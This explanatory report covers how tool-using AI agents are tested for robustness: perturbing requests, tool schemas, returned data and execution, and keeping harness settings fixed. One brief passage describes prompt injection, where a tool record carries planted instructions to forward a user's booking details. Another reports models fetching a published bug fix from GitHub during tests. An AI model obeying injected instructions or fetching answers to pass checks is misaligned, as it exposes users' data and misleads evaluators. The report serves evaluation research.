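# Testing the robustness of tool-using AI agents: fixed conditions, controlled perturbations and automated scoring

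## What a robustness test of a tool-using agent compares

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools are functions that a developer has made available to the model, such as searching flights, looking up a customer or issuing a refund. In real use the inputs are messier than in a benchmark. Customers phrase the same request in different ways, developers rename functions, databases return old records and servers time out. A robustness test measures how well an agent performs under these conditions. The tester runs the agent on a task, changes one thing about what the agent reads or how its tools behave, runs it again and compares the two results.

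### One tool call

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other software executes it, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives only this result and, before that, the *tool schema*, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose, arguments and argument types. It does not receive the code behind the tool. According to OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, tool descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the model's input. All the model's information about a tool is therefore text that somebody wrote, and a tester can rewrite it.

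*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to travel from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". The model receives the request and the schemas of the available tools, including two similar ones, `calculate_route` and `estimate_travel_time`. Both take the same three arguments (`origin`, `target` and `profile`, the means of transport), so the model has to use the tools' names, their descriptions and the last few words of the request to choose the correct one, `calculate_route`.

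Next the model fills in the arguments, `{"origin": "hotel", "target": "expo", "profile": "metro"}`. The surrounding software runs the function and returns a record that repeats the three arguments and adds a distance of 9 km and a duration of 22 minutes. The model reads the record and answers the user. This route planner is a stand-in with fixed answers; a real one would list stations and changes. This task needs only one call, but on longer tasks the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another call.

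Two layers of software surround the model, and papers do not always give them the same names. The *scaffold* is the code that turns the model into an agent: the system prompt, the loop that carries calls and results back and forth, the retries and the memory. The *harness* is the tester's software, which sets up each task, runs the agent, executes or simulates the tool calls, and records and scores the result. It requires a *task specification* for each task, consisting of the request, the starting state of the environment and the condition that counts as success. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run, with messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The *scorer* automatically decides whether the run succeeded. It can be a program, a set of rules or a language model, which is called an *LLM judge* in this role. A program is enough for the metro task because there is one right tool,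 one right set of arguments and one right record to report.

### The same task with one thing changed

The metro task as first written is the *clean condition*. A *perturbation* is a deliberate, recorded change to one part of what the agent reads or to how its tools behave. A *matched pair* is a clean run and a perturbed run of the same task that differ only in the perturbation. If a tester renames a tool and also updates the system prompt between the two runs, nobody can tell which change made the agent fail.

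Zheng and colleagues sort perturbations into four groups by where each one enters a tool call. The altered metro tasks below are illustrations based on the kinds of edit in their catalogue.

The mildest change to the request is a rewording. For example, the user says they are at the hotel, need to get to the expo, would rather take the metro, and wonder how to go. A harsher change adds a question about Sunday's weather, or has the user ask for a taxi and then switch to the metro. In each case, the correct route call is the same, with the same three arguments. The task gets harder when the change removes information. If the user never mentions the metro, a correct agent looks for the means of transport elsewhere in the conversation, or asks. A perturbed task is *recoverable* if the agent can still complete it using what it can see or ask for. If a task is not recoverable, failing to complete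 it is not evidence of a weakness in the agent.

The tester can also leave the request unchanged and edit the tool list. For example, the tester might rename `calculate_route` to `svc_rt_04` but keep its description and code the same. Or the tester might add a phrase about routes to the description of `estimate_travel_time`, which makes the two tools look more alike than they are. A correct agent reads the descriptions closely enough to call the route function in both cases.

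A test can change the data a tool returns after the agent has made the right call. The record might have its fields renamed and nested one level deeper, include a 31-minute bus trip beside the metro trip, or include an out-of-date duration from an earlier lookup beside the current one. The agent should still answer with the metro route, 9 km and 22 minutes. If the duration is missing, the agent should call the tool again or tell the user what it could not find. Guessing the duration counts as a failure, even if the guess is correct.

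The fourth point is execution. Making a tool fail on purpose, for example with a timeout or a truncated reply, is called *fault injection*. An agent should usually retry after a timeout, because the problem may be temporary, but usually not after the tool denies permission. Unlike changes at the other three points, a fault here can change the correct outcome of the task. If the route service stays down, for example, the agent should report that it has no route. In these cases, Zheng and colleagues therefore score both the final result and whether the agent correctly identifies the state of the call, the type of failure and whether a retry makes sense.

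A timeout is an *explicit* tool failure, one that the tool reports as an error. In an *implicit* failure, the tool returns wrong or incomplete data without reporting an error, as when it labels the bus trip as the metro. The agent then has to notice the problem by checking the data against something else.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a different division, treating written procedures and carried-over conversation as separate targets alongside the user's words and the tool descriptions. An agent that handles refunds depends on both procedures and earlier conversation, though the metro task is too small to include either.

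### Robustness, capability, consistency and security

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system as robust if it can maintain its "level of performance" when conditions change, a definition it takes from an international technical specification. This definition does not require the level to be high. *Capability* here means success on clean tasks, which is what most benchmarks report. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that average benchmark accuracy measures capability but does not settle the wider question of reliability.

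An agent can have either property without the other. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and their results include an example of each of the four combinations. The first number in each cell is the clean score and the second is the score under perturbation.

| | Keeps most of its score | Loses much of its score |
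|---|---|---|
| **Higher clean score** | GPT-5.6-Sol: 85.5, then 80.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 88.0, then 47.0 |
| **Lower clean score** | Kimi-K3: 40.0, then 39.0 | GLM-5.1: 56.0, then 33.3 |

A buyer who chose by clean score would pick DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ranks first of the ten agents on clean inputs but seventh on noisy ones. Choosing by robustness alone would give a worse result, because Kimi-K3 loses almost nothing to noise but still scores 39.0 on noisy inputs, against 47.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent's ranking also depends on the tasks and perturbations used. On Toolathlon, the other benchmark that Xu and colleagues used, Kimi-K3 lost more than a quarter of its score.

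*Consistency* is a separate matter again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as behaving the same way over repeated runs under identical conditions, which language models often fail to do. Two measures describe what happens over *k* runs of one task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds on a run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then

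pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k.

If an agent succeeds on each run with probability *p* = 0.8, the chance that at least one of three independent runs succeeds (pass@3) is 0.992, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.512. The agent therefore looks nearly perfect to a user who can tolerate failed attempts, but meets the needs of a user who can't only about half the time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) points out that real runs are often not independent, so these formulas are a guide and can't replace repeated runs.

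An agent can be consistent and still fail. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that calls `estimate_travel_time` on every run of the metro task and fails every time therefore scores 1. Inconsistency does make robustness harder to measure, though. If an agent succeeds on half its runs with or without a perturbation, the clean run will succeed and the perturbed run will fail in a quarter of matched pairs, even though the perturbation has no effect.

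Security concerns changes that an adversary makes. A robustness test imitates accidents, whereas an attacker has a goal and looks for whatever text achieves it. In a *prompt injection*, for instance, the attacker plants instructions in data that a tool will return, so that the metro record arrives with a note telling the agent to forward the user's booking details. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their reliability measures. Tests of security also need different scores. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports the share of attacks that succeed and the agent's success on its proper tasks, with and without an attack. The share of successful attacks would be misleading on its own, because a defence can lower it just by making the agent less likely to act. The vocabulary is not settled, and *RAISED* uses "robustness" for resistance to attack.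 But a good score on accidents is weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks, because an agent that ignores a stray misleading note may still follow one written to deceive it.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers edited the inputs of language models well before those models called tools. TextFooler replaced words with near-synonyms to mislead text classifiers, and PromptRobust altered the characters, words, sentences and meaning of prompts. Xu and colleagues observe that such studies largely treated the model as a fixed mapping from one text to one response. Because the studies involved no tools, they could not test the effects of renaming tool schemas or corrupting the records that tools return.

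Software engineers developed *metamorphic testing* because testers often have no answer key. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to verify that a path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*, so the tester can run the program both ways and compare the results. A mismatch reveals a bug even when nobody knows the true distance, though a match doesn't prove the answers correct, because both could be wrong. The metro tool should pass the same check. If the line runs both ways, the shortest route from the expo to the hotel is also 9 km.

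Agent testers have adapted the idea. Gupta pairs requests that should leave the environment in the same final state, such as the same meeting booked, even if the agent takes different steps to reach it. These tests usually have an answer key, and the relation allows one key to be used for every rewording of the task. A single mismatch proves an error in the examples of Chen and colleagues because their programs are deterministic, but it may be due to chance when an agent's runs vary.

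Fault injection has long been used to test hardware and software. Gupta borrows a form of it called *chaos engineering*, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a live system to see whether the whole can withstand it. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a Netflix program called Chaos Monkey, which shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers were around to respond. More elaborate experiments have a control group. To learn whether streaming depends on the service that records where a viewer stopped watching, the engineers would block that service for a small group of users, leave a second group alone, and compare how many streams start per second in each. A tester with a simulated environment can instead run the same task twice, with and without the fault, and so doesn't need to compare two groups of different people.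 However, the realism of the simulated faults is limited by what the tester can imagine.

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early robustness test for tool use. Its opening example is a weather tool renamed from `Get_Weather` to `ABC`. Models no longer use the tool properly after the change, although it works as before. In the noisiest condition, GPT-4 chose the right tool 58% of the time, down from 80%, while people given the same material dropped by less than three points. These figures are dated, since GPT-4 is several model generations old. Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that renamed tools were among the mildest of their perturbations and that missing evidence in a tool's reply was the hardest.

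## What the harness must hold fixed

It is hard to make the perturbation the only difference between the two runs of a matched pair. An agent's score depends on many things besides the model and the perturbation, and outside companies control some of them and can change them without notice. The table lists what can change between a clean run and a perturbed one, how a harness holds it fixed, and the false conclusion a tester may draw if it changes.

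| Control | How the harness pins it | False conclusion if it drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool schemas | Save the exact text the model receives and compare it before each run | A reworded description looks like an effect of the perturbation |
| System prompt | Keep one versioned file for both runs | The agent seems to grow careful under faults, when a new prompt told it to double-check |
| Task specification | Version the request, starting state and success condition together | A corrected answer key looks like a change in the agent |
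| Starting state | Restore a snapshot before each run, including the clock and random seeds | The second run finds that the refund has already gone out, and the tester blames the perturbation |
| Scaffold | Pin one release | A new way of shortening long conversations looks like forgetfulness in the model |
| Retry policy | Fix which errors trigger a retry, how many times and after what wait | The agent gets credit for recovering from timeouts that the scaffold retried for it |
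| Turn and time limits | Use the same limits and log why each run stopped | A slow server looks like an agent that cannot finish |
| Decoding settings | Fix the temperature, reasoning effort and maximum reply length | A smaller reasoning budget looks like sensitivity to noise |
| Simulated user | Fix its model, prompt and settings | A more helpful user looks like a more robust agent |
| Model version | Request a dated release and alternate clean and perturbed runs | A provider's update looks like an effect of the perturbation |
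| Scorer version | Score both runs with the same version | A stricter scorer looks like a weaker agent |

A fixed setting does not have to be a good one. A poor system prompt lowers the scores both with and without the perturbation, but the difference between them can still show how well the agent handles the perturbation under that prompt. If someone improves the prompt between the two runs, the improvement may hide the drop caused by the perturbation.

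### Where the controls slip

For AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues ran all ten models in one scaffold, Codex CLI, with one system prompt and one retry policy, which allowed three attempts after a rate-limit or timeout error, with waits that started at 30 seconds and grew. Toolathlon runs stopped after 200 turns, and APEX-Agents runs after 30 minutes. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, stayed at each provider's default, and Kimi's service accepts only a value of 1. Decoding settings therefore match within each pair but not across the ten models. This is enough to measure one model's drop, but it makes the ranking of models less certain.

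Scaffolds are hard to pin to one version because popular ones have more than two releases a day, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which uses "harness" for what this report calls the scaffold. Liu and Han pinned their versions, but their runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still span several releases.

Limits on output length or turns can distort a score unnoticed. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in three scaffolds on about 445 programming tasks, one scaffold, OpenCode, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode does not continue replies that hit the cap on output length, and its deficit was associated with those replies. A limit can also affect a clean run and its perturbed partner differently. Xu and colleagues found that a few perturbed runs turned into long loops, and a turn cap stops those runs but not the clean runs they are paired with.

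The harness must also hold fixed the service that hosts the model and the parser that reads its tool calls. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, note that a prompt can work through OpenAI's own service and fail the content filter on Microsoft's Azure. Some scaffolds extract tool calls from the model's plain text, and a strict parser rejects a call with a stray comma that a permissive one repairs. Both the blocked prompt and the rejected call are scored as failures by the agent.

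The starting state includes everything the agent can reach. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug from GitHub in 71% of trials. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

An unstable scorer can make two methods appear to differ more than they do. ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark built on thousands of public web APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each task was solvable and whether the agent had solved it. Tasks it judged unsolvable counted as passes. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods on the same 200 tasks, three times each. The pass rate averaged 34% for step-by-step reasoning and 51% for a tree search that can back up and try again. But the judge accepted about the same number of answers from both, 16 to 20 for step-by-step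 reasoning and 17 to 22 for tree search. Most of the gap arose because the judge labelled 54 to 68 tasks unsolvable in the tree-search runs and only 23 to 40 in the others, although the tasks were identical. To make such problems traceable, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties every verdict to the version of the work that was checked, the version of the checker and the identity of the environment.

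Testers also need a rule for runs that never finish. Xu and colleagues report results for only 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks, because the others did not complete the clean run and all twelve perturbations within the computing budget. Every comparison uses the same 25 tasks on both sides, so the comparisons are valid. But tasks that finish within the budget may be shorter or easier than the rest, so the average drop may not hold for all 79.

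### Live, cached, simulated and local tools

Live tools are the most realistic, but tests that use them are the hardest to repeat. When Guo and colleagues checked ToolBench's APIs, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. The four methods they reran also scored lower than ToolBench had reported. A clean run in January and a perturbed run in March would have used different sets of tools. Even on a single day, a metro line closure between the two runs could change a live route planner's answers.

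*StableToolBench* replaces the live services with a server that stores each reply under the tool's name and exact arguments, so repeating a call returns the same reply. If there is no stored reply, the server tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible reply from the tool's documentation and up to five real examples. The server then stores the new reply from either source. The benchmark is still in use. *Notation Matters* (2026) ran 330 of its tasks to compare data formats for agents.

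About 97% of calls found a stored reply for methods whose earlier calls had helped fill the store, compared with between 76% and 91% for newer models. A perturbation often makes an agent call tools differently, so in a matched pair the clean run may get mostly recorded replies while the perturbed run gets more invented ones. The runs would then differ in the source of their replies as well as in the perturbation. A tester can at least freeze the store, log whether each reply was recorded or invented, and compare the shares between the two runs.

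Simulated API replies can look right to a person and still lack what an agent needs. Guo and colleagues showed three people real and simulated replies from 70 APIs, and the people could not reliably tell them apart. But in a follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 158 new tasks with real APIs and again with GPT-4o imitating them, and the agents scored much lower with the imitation.

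The follow-up's own simulator, MirrorAPI, is a small model trained on about 95,000 requests and replies from more than 7,000 APIs. Agents scored about the same with it as with the real tools. Testers can also keep a copy of this small open model so that the simulator stays the same, whereas GPT-4 Turbo could change between tests. However, MirrorAPI's replies are much less exact for APIs absent from its training data. On BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 35.6 for those APIs and 74 to 86 for the others.

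Simulation also removes failures that a tester may want to study. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools, scores hardly changed, because the server generated the missing replies. MirrorAPI does not simulate connection problems, though a tester could add them by hand. Removing failures can also change which method looks better. With fewer broken APIs, tree search had a smaller advantage over step-by-step reasoning than expected, probably because there was less to retry.

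The last option is to write the tools as local functions that always return the same output for the same arguments. This gives the tester the most control, but the tools include only the behavior their author thought of.

For tasks that involve files or running code, the whole computer must start in the same state every time. A harness can do this by starting each run in a fresh container, which is an isolated, disposable copy of a computer's software. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and Harbor both support this. Harbor defines each task by an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor's format. Because the conversion itself could change scores, they ran the same agents several times on both the original and converted versions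 and compared the average scores.

A container also reproduces mistakes exactly. In four tasks converted from the benchmark GAIA2, Harbor never triggered the events the scorer was waiting for, so every agent timed out. Across more than 30 benchmarks, human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest remaining tasks as broken.

### Replaying a recorded run

Another way to control a test is to record a run, repeat the agent's actions in a fresh environment up to some step, and change one thing there. The clean and perturbed runs then share every action up to that step. This works only if the replay restores the earlier state.

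Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as Spotify and Gmail. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs, with no model involved, and accepted a replay if its printed output, database changes and scorer's result all matched the original. When they set the random seed once at the start, 42 of the 71 replays passed, compared with 68 when they reset the random-number generator before every step.

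In 25 of the 29 rejected replays, the first mismatch was in text about when a login token expires, and 24 of those 25 still made the right database changes and got the right verdict. A live agent might react to the different text, though, so the tester cannot ignore it. The other four replays are more worrying. Their printed output and verdict matched the original, but the phone app's database held different data, which a tester who compared only outputs and scores would have missed.

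Replays of the same run can pass every check and still differ. Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two accepted replays of one run whose databases matched. The replies matched, but the resulting database entries did not, because the replays' random-number generators had reached different positions. Setting both generators to the same position removed the difference.

Recordings also raise a privacy problem because they copy prompts, the agent's state and tool arguments, any of which may contain passwords or personal data. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for regression-testing agents by replay, removes sensitive values before it writes anything to disk.

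### How ToolRobustBench builds its pairs

Zheng and colleagues wrote ToolRobustBench's 40 tools as local functions, in 12 groups including weather, calendars, email, shopping, databases and security. Each tool has a hand-written schema, limits on its arguments and code with fixed outputs. The main experiments use 16 of the 40, sampled with the published seed 20260511, so anyone with the code can draw the same 16.

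A program then builds the clean tasks by filling request templates with concrete values and attaching the correct tool, arguments and expected result. GPT helped vary the wording of the templates, but ordinary code produces the final records. The program keeps a task only if executing the correct call returns the expected result. For the metro task, it runs `calculate_route` and checks that the expected record comes back. This catches a wrong answer key before any agent sees the task, but it does not catch a request that a sensible reader could take two ways.

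Perturbed versions come from templates that always make the same edit to the same task. The templates cover 14 kinds of edit, each in a light, medium and heavy form. For example, a light renaming gives a tool another readable name, and a stronger one gives it a name that looks like an internal code. Each edit has a strength score, and the program stops with an error unless the scores rise from light to heavy. The scores describe how much the edit degrades the information, so an agent may still find a medium edit harder than a heavy one.

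With 48 clean tasks, each model has 14 × 3 × 48 = 2,016 perturbed runs. It also runs the 48 clean tasks once for each of the four groups of perturbations, which adds 192 runs. Seven models therefore produce 7 × (2,016 + 192) = 15,456 runs.

The design is much less realistic than live use because each task needs only one call and the tools have no logins, rate limits or lasting side effects. Zheng and colleagues expect their broad findings, but not their exact success rates, to carry over to live APIs. They accessed the seven models through different providers, so some differences between models may come from the connection.

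### Simulated users

In the customer-service tests of τ-bench and its successors, a second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants. This makes the tests cheap and repeatable, but the simulated customer can also make mistakes.

*τ²-Bench* (2025) calls a simulated user's error critical if it prevents the agent from completing the task, for example when the user contradicts their own goal, and benign if the agent can still succeed. It made errors rarer in its telecom tasks by using an environment that limits what the user can do. Reviewers found critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) and judged 4 of 312 user replies incorrect in *AppWorld-UL* (2026). *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the tau benchmark, chooses its simulated user by comparing the error rates of several candidate models.

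A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and pushed back less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that tests with simulated users underestimate agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

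The choice of model for the simulated user also changes the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, it changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. In *AppWorld-UL*, an agent built on GPT-5.5 scored 39.2 when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did. *AppWorld-UL* treats this variation as small, and it is small when comparing very different agents. But GPT-5.6-Sol lost only 4.9 points to perturbation on APEX-Agents, so switching the simulated user between two runs could hide or double a drop of that size.

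A talkative simulated user can undo a perturbation that removes information from the request. In AgentPerturb, the agent has to ask for the missing detail before the simulated user supplies it. If the user volunteers it, an agent that would never have asked gets credit for robustness. Fixing the user's model and prompt does not prevent this, so the harness should check each conversation for it.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

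A robustness test can be reproducible in three ways, and they are easy to confuse.

ToolRobustBench generates all its tools, tasks and edits from fixed code so that another team can rebuild the same inputs.

Reproducibility can also mean getting the same scores again. This also depends on the model, which its provider may update or withdraw. Average scores can repeat well even when scores on individual tasks do not. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) ran one agent three times with identical settings, and the three averages differed by at most 0.4 points, but the score on an individual task changed by an average of 5.9 points from one run to another.

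The third is that another team, with its own tasks and scaffold, reaches the same conclusion. Reusing the original data cannot show this. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that its own shared records "are not independent replications". The conclusion may also depend on a setting that the first team held fixed. Liu and Han cite Mahmud and colleagues (2026), who reworded tasks without changing their meaning and found that the most robust model under one scaffold was not the most robust under another. Two teams using different scaffolds could therefore each get repeatable results and still disagree about which model is most robust.

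### Should every model run in the same scaffold?

Zhu and colleagues argue that researchers comparing models should run them all in one standard scaffold and environment. They compare this to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air constant so that engineers can measure the wing, even though it does not reproduce real flight. Without a standard, a model's score partly reflects the prompt it was given. One benchmark's prompt runs to about 200 words, while smolagents, an open-source agent library, uses about 2,000 words with worked examples and a planning procedure. The choice of scaffold can change scores substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code.

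The Holistic Agent Leaderboard comes closest to the standard Zhu and colleagues propose, because it ran several models through one scaffold based on smolagents. Harbor does not meet the standard, because each agent uses its own scaffold. Zhu and colleagues would publish the standard in numbered versions and never compare scores across versions. They do not want to restrict companies' products, which they would measure separately.

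On average, the scaffold probably matters less than the most striking examples suggest. In the 54 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ran, the range of estimated effects was 5.2 times as wide for models as for scaffolds. In *InfoOrgBench*, scaffolds moved the average score by less than a point either way, while models differed by up to 27.2 points. Some large gaps may partly be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold on 15 τ-bench tasks, and one model's success rate moved by 27 percentage points. This is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two.

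Liu and Han have the best evidence on the effect of scaffolds, because they also reran each model with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as in the unchanged reruns. But particular combinations of model and scaffold made a real difference. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B but beat another scaffold by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *SciWorkBench* (2026) likewise found that the better of two scaffolds depended on the model.

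Because scaffolds don't help or hurt all models equally, the choice of a standard scaffold partly determines which model ranks first. A model may also have trained with a particular scaffold, and Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), whom Liu and Han cite, found that such models can lose up to 29 points when they move to another. The same problem may affect AgentPerturb's results, because all ten of its models ran in Codex CLI, which OpenAI makes for its own models. This may have given GPT-5.6-Sol an advantage, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 lost a smaller share of their scores than it did on APEX-Agents.

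Zhu and colleagues respond to the criticism that controlled tests are artificial by comparing them to written exams. An exam cannot cover the whole job, but someone who fails it is unlikely to do the job well. This analogy assumes that failure is the candidate's fault. Liu and Han discuss an earlier comparison of five scaffolds in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so someone who saw only the lower score would have rejected a capable agent.

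*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds when the aim is to judge the model, and the deployed scaffold when the aim is to judge the product. It measured how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with wide uncertainty, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. In a robustness test, a company about to launch a refund agent should therefore keep its own scaffold fixed while measuring the drop in performance. A researcher who wants to call one model more robust than another should first check that their order stays the same when the scaffold changes.

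## What makes a perturbation controlled and fair

A test can be unfair even when the harness holds everything else fixed, because the perturbation itself can be flawed. If an edit changes the correct answer or removes a fact that no agent could recover, the perturbed run fails for a reason that has little to do with robustness. Five conditions guard against most of these problems.

### Five conditions and how tests break them

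A perturbation should change exactly one part of the task. Rewording a whole request counts as one change because everything else stays the same. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has 22 types of perturbation, six of which mislead the agent about a tool's cost or speed. In one example, a user wants to add lunch with friends to a calendar, and the correct tool is `AddAgenda`. The perturbed version adds the sentence "Please use a cost-effective option" to the request, adds a second tool named `AddAgenda_1`, and changes the order of the tools. These six types lower performance the most, by about 40 percentage points on average, but it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the extra sentence and how much from the extra tool. A third run with only the extra sentence would help to separate the two effects.

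A perturbation must not change the user's goal. To illustrate a false detail in a request, Xu and colleagues describe a coding task in which the user asks for the code to go on the `release` branch instead of `main` (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). An agent that puts the code on `release` has done what the user asked. Under AgentPerturb's own rules, an edit is invalid if it makes a different answer correct, so this edit is fair only if something else the agent can see shows that the user meant `main`.

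In AgentRobustBench, a request about a gene mutation originally requires the tool `mutation_type.find`. The perturbed version adds a tool named `mut_type.find` and makes it the correct answer, so an agent that repeats its originally correct call fails. The perturbation is meant to test whether agents compare the tools' advertised costs, but this request doesn't mention cost. Perturbations with abbreviated names like this one caused the largest drops in their group.

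The correct answer must also be recoverable from the altered task. Zhou and colleagues had a language model add typing errors to requests and told it to leave proper nouns alone, but it still changed a patient's name to "Jonh" and a doctor's to "Dr. Smmith". If the answer key keeps the original spelling, an agent that copies the names exactly as given fails, and in a single-request test it cannot ask for the right spelling. Such cases seem to be rare. When another model rated 196 altered texts from 1 to 5 on how well they kept their meaning, none scored below 3, and the texts with misspelled names were among the few that scored 3. Other kinds of edit are riskier. In a human check of the heaviest missing-evidence edits in ToolRobustBench, the answer to the unedited task could be at least partly recovered in only 35% of cases.

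A changed task must still run. An edit that leaves a stray bracket in a configuration file can stop the container from starting, and the agent is then marked as failing a task it never saw. Similarly, OpenAI's library for building agents had a bug that made it hang when two servers offered tools with the same name. Reproducing this in a live harness would test the library, because the model might never get to choose a tool. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the model both tools in a list and scoring the call it writes.

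Finally, every agent should get the same change. This is easy with edited text, because the tester can write the edit once and reuse it. Random faults are harder to equalise. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call a 40% chance of a failure or a corrupted reply. Without a limit on faults, an agent that makes four calls would have a 13% chance of encountering none, and an agent that makes ten would have a 0.6% chance. An agent that double-checks its work therefore faces a harder test, because it makes more calls. Bench2Robust caps the random faults in a run, which reduces this difference but does not remove it. AgentRobustBench instead puts one fault on the first tool call of every run, so every model encounters it at the same step.

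### What a failure shows

What a failure reveals depends on the kind of change. The table applies three kinds to the metro task.

| Kind of change | Example | What a correct agent does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning stays the same | The field `duration` becomes `travel_time` | Makes the same call and gives the same answer | The agent depended on particular wording |
| Information is missing or wrong, but there is a way back | The record has no duration | Calls again, checks another source or asks | The agent did not look, check or ask |
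| A tool fails to run | The route service times out | Retries, uses another tool or reports the problem | The agent responded badly to the fault |

Changes that keep the meaning give the clearest evidence, because the correct actions are the same in both runs and only the new wording or chance can explain a drop in performance. The tester still has to check that the meaning is unchanged. In one of Zhou and colleagues' rewritten tool descriptions, "standard deviation" became "variance measure". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that needs a standard deviation of 2 might reasonably enter 4.

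A drop in score is harder to interpret when information is missing or wrong. The perturbed task takes more steps, and even a careful person might do worse on it, so the agent's score on the original task is no longer quite the right standard. It is better to compare the agent with people given the same altered material, as Ye and colleagues did for RoTBench.

With execution faults, the result can also depend on luck. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the fault happens to go away by itself, and an agent that retries sensibly looks weak if the fault happens to persist. Chen and colleagues remove this luck by deciding in advance what each run requires. In some runs, the original tool will work if the agent tries again. In others, it stays blocked, but a different tool gives the same data. In the rest, every route is blocked and the agent should hand the problem to a person. Chen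 and colleagues used this last group for training and left it out of the main evaluation, because the benchmarks they build on give credit only for completed tasks.

Retrying may work too easily in the first group, because Bench2Robust never injects a random fault into the same tool more than twice in a row. An agent that retries after any error message, up to three attempts in total, will always get past these faults. The faults are also simpler than real ones, because whenever a tool reports an error in Bench2Robust, the requested action has not happened. A real refund request can time out after the money has been sent, and retrying it might then pay the customer twice.

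Benchmarks also differ in which response to an error they count as correct. AgentRobustBench gives full credit only if the agent calls the correct tool again, even after an error for invalid or expired credentials. Zheng and colleagues usually treat a denied permission as a reason not to retry. An agent that stops and tells the user about the problem could therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

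### Three hard cases

A perturbation can remove a detail that the agent could still ask for. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the agent calculates how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for the target, and the target earns $466 million, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million. The perturbation removed the 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition.

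It is fair to count this as a failure, because the agent could have asked the user, and the missing number also appeared twice in a slide deck among its files. AgentPerturb requires the agent to ask for missing information, but an agent that found the number in the deck would not need to ask, so a fair rule would give it credit too. The tester should also count questions in the clean runs. Otherwise an agent that asks about everything would look robust, even though its users would find it tiresome.

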